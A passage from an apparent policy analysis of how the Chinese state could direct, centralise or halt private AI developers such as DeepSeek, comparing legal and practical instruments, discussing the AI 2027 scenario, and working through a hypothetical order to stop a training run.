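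Changing a developer's owner gives the state the most complete legal control but takes the longest. Normally the developer would have to be insolvent, as Unigroup was, or the state would have to press its founder to sell. The state could probably apply the mobilisation law even to a solvent developer in wartime, and perhaps during an embargo. Invoking that law would be the most disruptive choice, however, because it would alarm foreign governments and every other private company.

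Of the six tools, computing power and working groups look the most useful for directing research. Losing chips affects a developer immediately, and a working group can give detailed instructions. A new owner would arrive too late to affect a model already in training. Before using any of these tools, officials would almost certainly try an informal instruction, which takes no effort and has usually worked.

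Some companies are more exposed to such instructions than others. Alibaba and ByteDance have large businesses that depend on licences, so officials can threaten their shopping or video services to get their way on AI. DeepSeek has little other business to threaten, but its founder, Liang Wenfeng, lives in China and wants a stock market listing. Moonshot has an offshore parent but would need Chinese regulators' approval to go public. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, already trades in Hong Kong, so the presence of a working group at the company would soon become public and could drive away investors.

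### Where the cases fit badly

Most of the takeovers followed insolvency or fraud. Anbang, Baoshang and Evergrande could not have continued for long as they were, whereas DeepSeek raised more than 150 billion yuan in 2026 and has no known fraud case against it. A takeover like Anbang's is therefore unlikely for DeepSeek. But being solvent and free of fraud cases protects a company much less against government orders. Manus was growing quickly when Beijing undid its sale, and ByteDance was solvent when it was ordered to close its joke app.

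AI researchers are harder for the state to keep than hotels or aircraft, because researchers can resign and rival companies are eager to hire them. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (David Lin, 2026) describes developers offering millions to recruit each other's staff. One ChinaTalk contributor writes that everyone good on Alibaba's Qwen team has already quit, which is surely an exaggeration but suggests how quickly a strong team can shrink even without state intervention.

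Exit bans would stop researchers from moving abroad but not from joining another developer in Beijing. Officials could tell other developers not to hire them. Even then, a researcher who stays unwillingly may contribute little, and nobody can easily prove that he is holding back ideas.

A company can withdraw a model the same day if customers can reach it only online. Once the company publishes the weights, however, anyone can copy them, and an order to take down the original page does not affect the copies. In the Anbang case, by contrast, the takeover group could recover assets years later. Officials who worry about a dangerous open model must therefore act before release, which makes the export rules more important than their mild wording suggests.

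### Would Beijing centralise its AI work?

The best-known account of a Chinese state takeover of AI is fictional. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) presents a month-by-month scenario of rapid AI progress as one of many possible futures. In the scenario, China has about 12 percent of the world's computing power for AI and is about six months behind the leading American company. To catch up, the Chinese leader begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 and makes the companies share their findings immediately.

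Over the following year, the best researchers join a collective led by "DeepCent", a fictional developer. The state builds them a closed zone with secure housing and offices beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. The collective soon uses almost half of China's AI computing power, and the zone receives more than 80 percent of new chips.

The argument for doing this rests on scarcity. Suppose that five developers have 20,000 chips each and that a leading model needs 100,000 chips for 90 days:

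- Each developer alone would need 450 days.
- With all the chips in one place, they could finish in 90.
- Meanwhile, the five would have no chips left for anything else.

The real gain would be smaller, because chips of different makes in different cities do not work well as one machine. Pooling also would not give China more chips. In *AI 2027*, China has 12 percent of the world's computing power, and the collective has about half of that, or only 6 percent of the world's total.

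China has centralised research before. A ChinaTalk contributor cites the secret programmes that built the country's nuclear bombs and first satellite, and the hidden industrial towns of Mao's "Third Front". She thinks a frontier model would be easier to hide than a factory, since outsiders do not know which chips a data centre contains.

The opposing argument is that competition has served Beijing well and that officials could not run the laboratories themselves. David Lin counts more than thirty provincial governments supporting rival AI companies. Anhui's AI plan gives competition with other regions as the reason for investing. In the price wars between developers, ByteDance cut the price of one model by 99 percent in 2024, and DeepSeek cut the price of one of its own by 75 percent in 2026. Lin concludes that market forces drive Chinese AI as much as the state does. The term "managed pluralism",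 from *China's Approach to AI* (Yu 2026), describes this mixture well.

The government's lack of expertise is an obstacle, but not a permanent one. As another ChinaTalk contributor notes, the people who know enough to brief the government also have a stake in the AI race. Yuyuan Tantian replies, in effect, that testing a model for dangers costs much less than training one, so government bodies can learn to do it. That is true of testing, but choosing which experiment to run next takes a different skill, and most of the people who have it work for the leading developers.

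The state has its own researchers. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a project by Huawei and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to combine large models with agents that interact with their surroundings.

By early December 2026, events fitted the second argument better. There was no public sign of a merger between the leading developers or of a zone like the one at Tianwan. DeepSeek had raised money from 31 investors, and its founder still controlled it. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reported that three more big technology companies were building their own models.

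*AI 2027* correctly predicted that AI would get the attention of China's leaders, but not what followed. Officials began closed-door talks on restricting foreign access to the best models in June 2026, and in July Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference that AI must always remain under human control. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that the talks also covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. The merger in the *AI 2027* scenario takes a year from mid-2026, so its final stage is not yet due. A secret project may also exist, but the best-known researchers could hardly have left to join one while their employers kept releasing models.

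Four ChinaTalk contributors estimated in July how Beijing would treat the first Chinese model as capable as Mythos. They put the chance that the state would restrict it to laboratories and ministries at 10, 15, 20 and 45 percent. Three of the four thought a staged release, with ministries and trusted companies getting access first, was the most likely outcome or tied for most likely. These are guesses by four colleagues, who made them before the October rules, which favour openness more than the summer's talks had suggested.

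The leadership could come to favor pooling the developers' resources in a crisis, such as an embargo on the chips China can still buy or proof that an American model had broken into Chinese government networks. Even then, Beijing would probably start with computing power and leave the research teams where they are. Moving chips is easier than merging rival laboratories, and officials could reverse the move if the policy failed.

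### An order to halt a training run

Suppose a private developer in Beijing is 30 days into a 90-day training run on 40,000 chips. It owns 25,000 of them and rents 10,000 from a state telecoms company and 5,000 in Malaysia. An early version of the model can break into well-defended networks, and officials want to stop the run. They might have learned of this ability from an employee, or from Washington through the channel for AI incidents that the two governments set up in September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

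They would first telephone the founder. If he agreed, engineers could stop the run within minutes, including the part in Malaysia. He very probably would agree, for the same reasons that ByteDance closed its app and the founders of Manus went to Beijing. The instruments matter if he refuses or stalls:

| Instrument | Effect on the run | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of public services | None; the CAC can only refuse the finished chatbot | Not applicable |
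| Export rules | None; the ministry can only restrict transfers abroad | Not applicable |
| Special management share | None, unless the charter requires the director's consent | Days, for a board meeting |
| Voting majority | A new board orders a halt | About two weeks, the usual notice for a shareholders' meeting |
| State computing power | The 10,000 chips rented from the state go offline | Hours |
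| Working group | Officials tell the managers to stop | About a week, judging by HNA |
| Detention of the founder | Deputies may stop the run or continue it | Hours for the arrest |
| Change of owner | None; the run finishes long before | About a year, judging by Unigroup |
| Mobilisation law | A binding order to halt | Days or less, once the leaders decide |

Withdrawing the state's chips would delay the model but not stop it. The remaining 60 days of work on 40,000 chips amount to 2.4 million chip-days. If the engineers could continue on the other 30,000 chips, they would need 80 days and finish 20 days late. Officials could shut down most of those chips by having the state-owned grid company cut the data centre's power. That would leave only the 5,000 chips in Malaysia, which would need at least 480 days to complete the run.

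Detaining the founder does not always stop a company's work. Xiao Jianhua's managers kept his companies running after he was detained. The deputies at a small AI developer would more likely be frightened into stopping, but they might also be the only people who could tell officials what the model can do, so frightening them could leave officials without that information.

Stopping the run would not remove the model, because developers save copies during training so that they can resume after a fault. The copy from day 30 could already have the ability that worried the officials. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model with 2 trillion parameters take up 4 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. A working group would have to find every copy, including those in Malaysia, and decide whether to delete them, guard them or hand them to the security services. It would need the developer's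 engineers to confirm that it had found them all.
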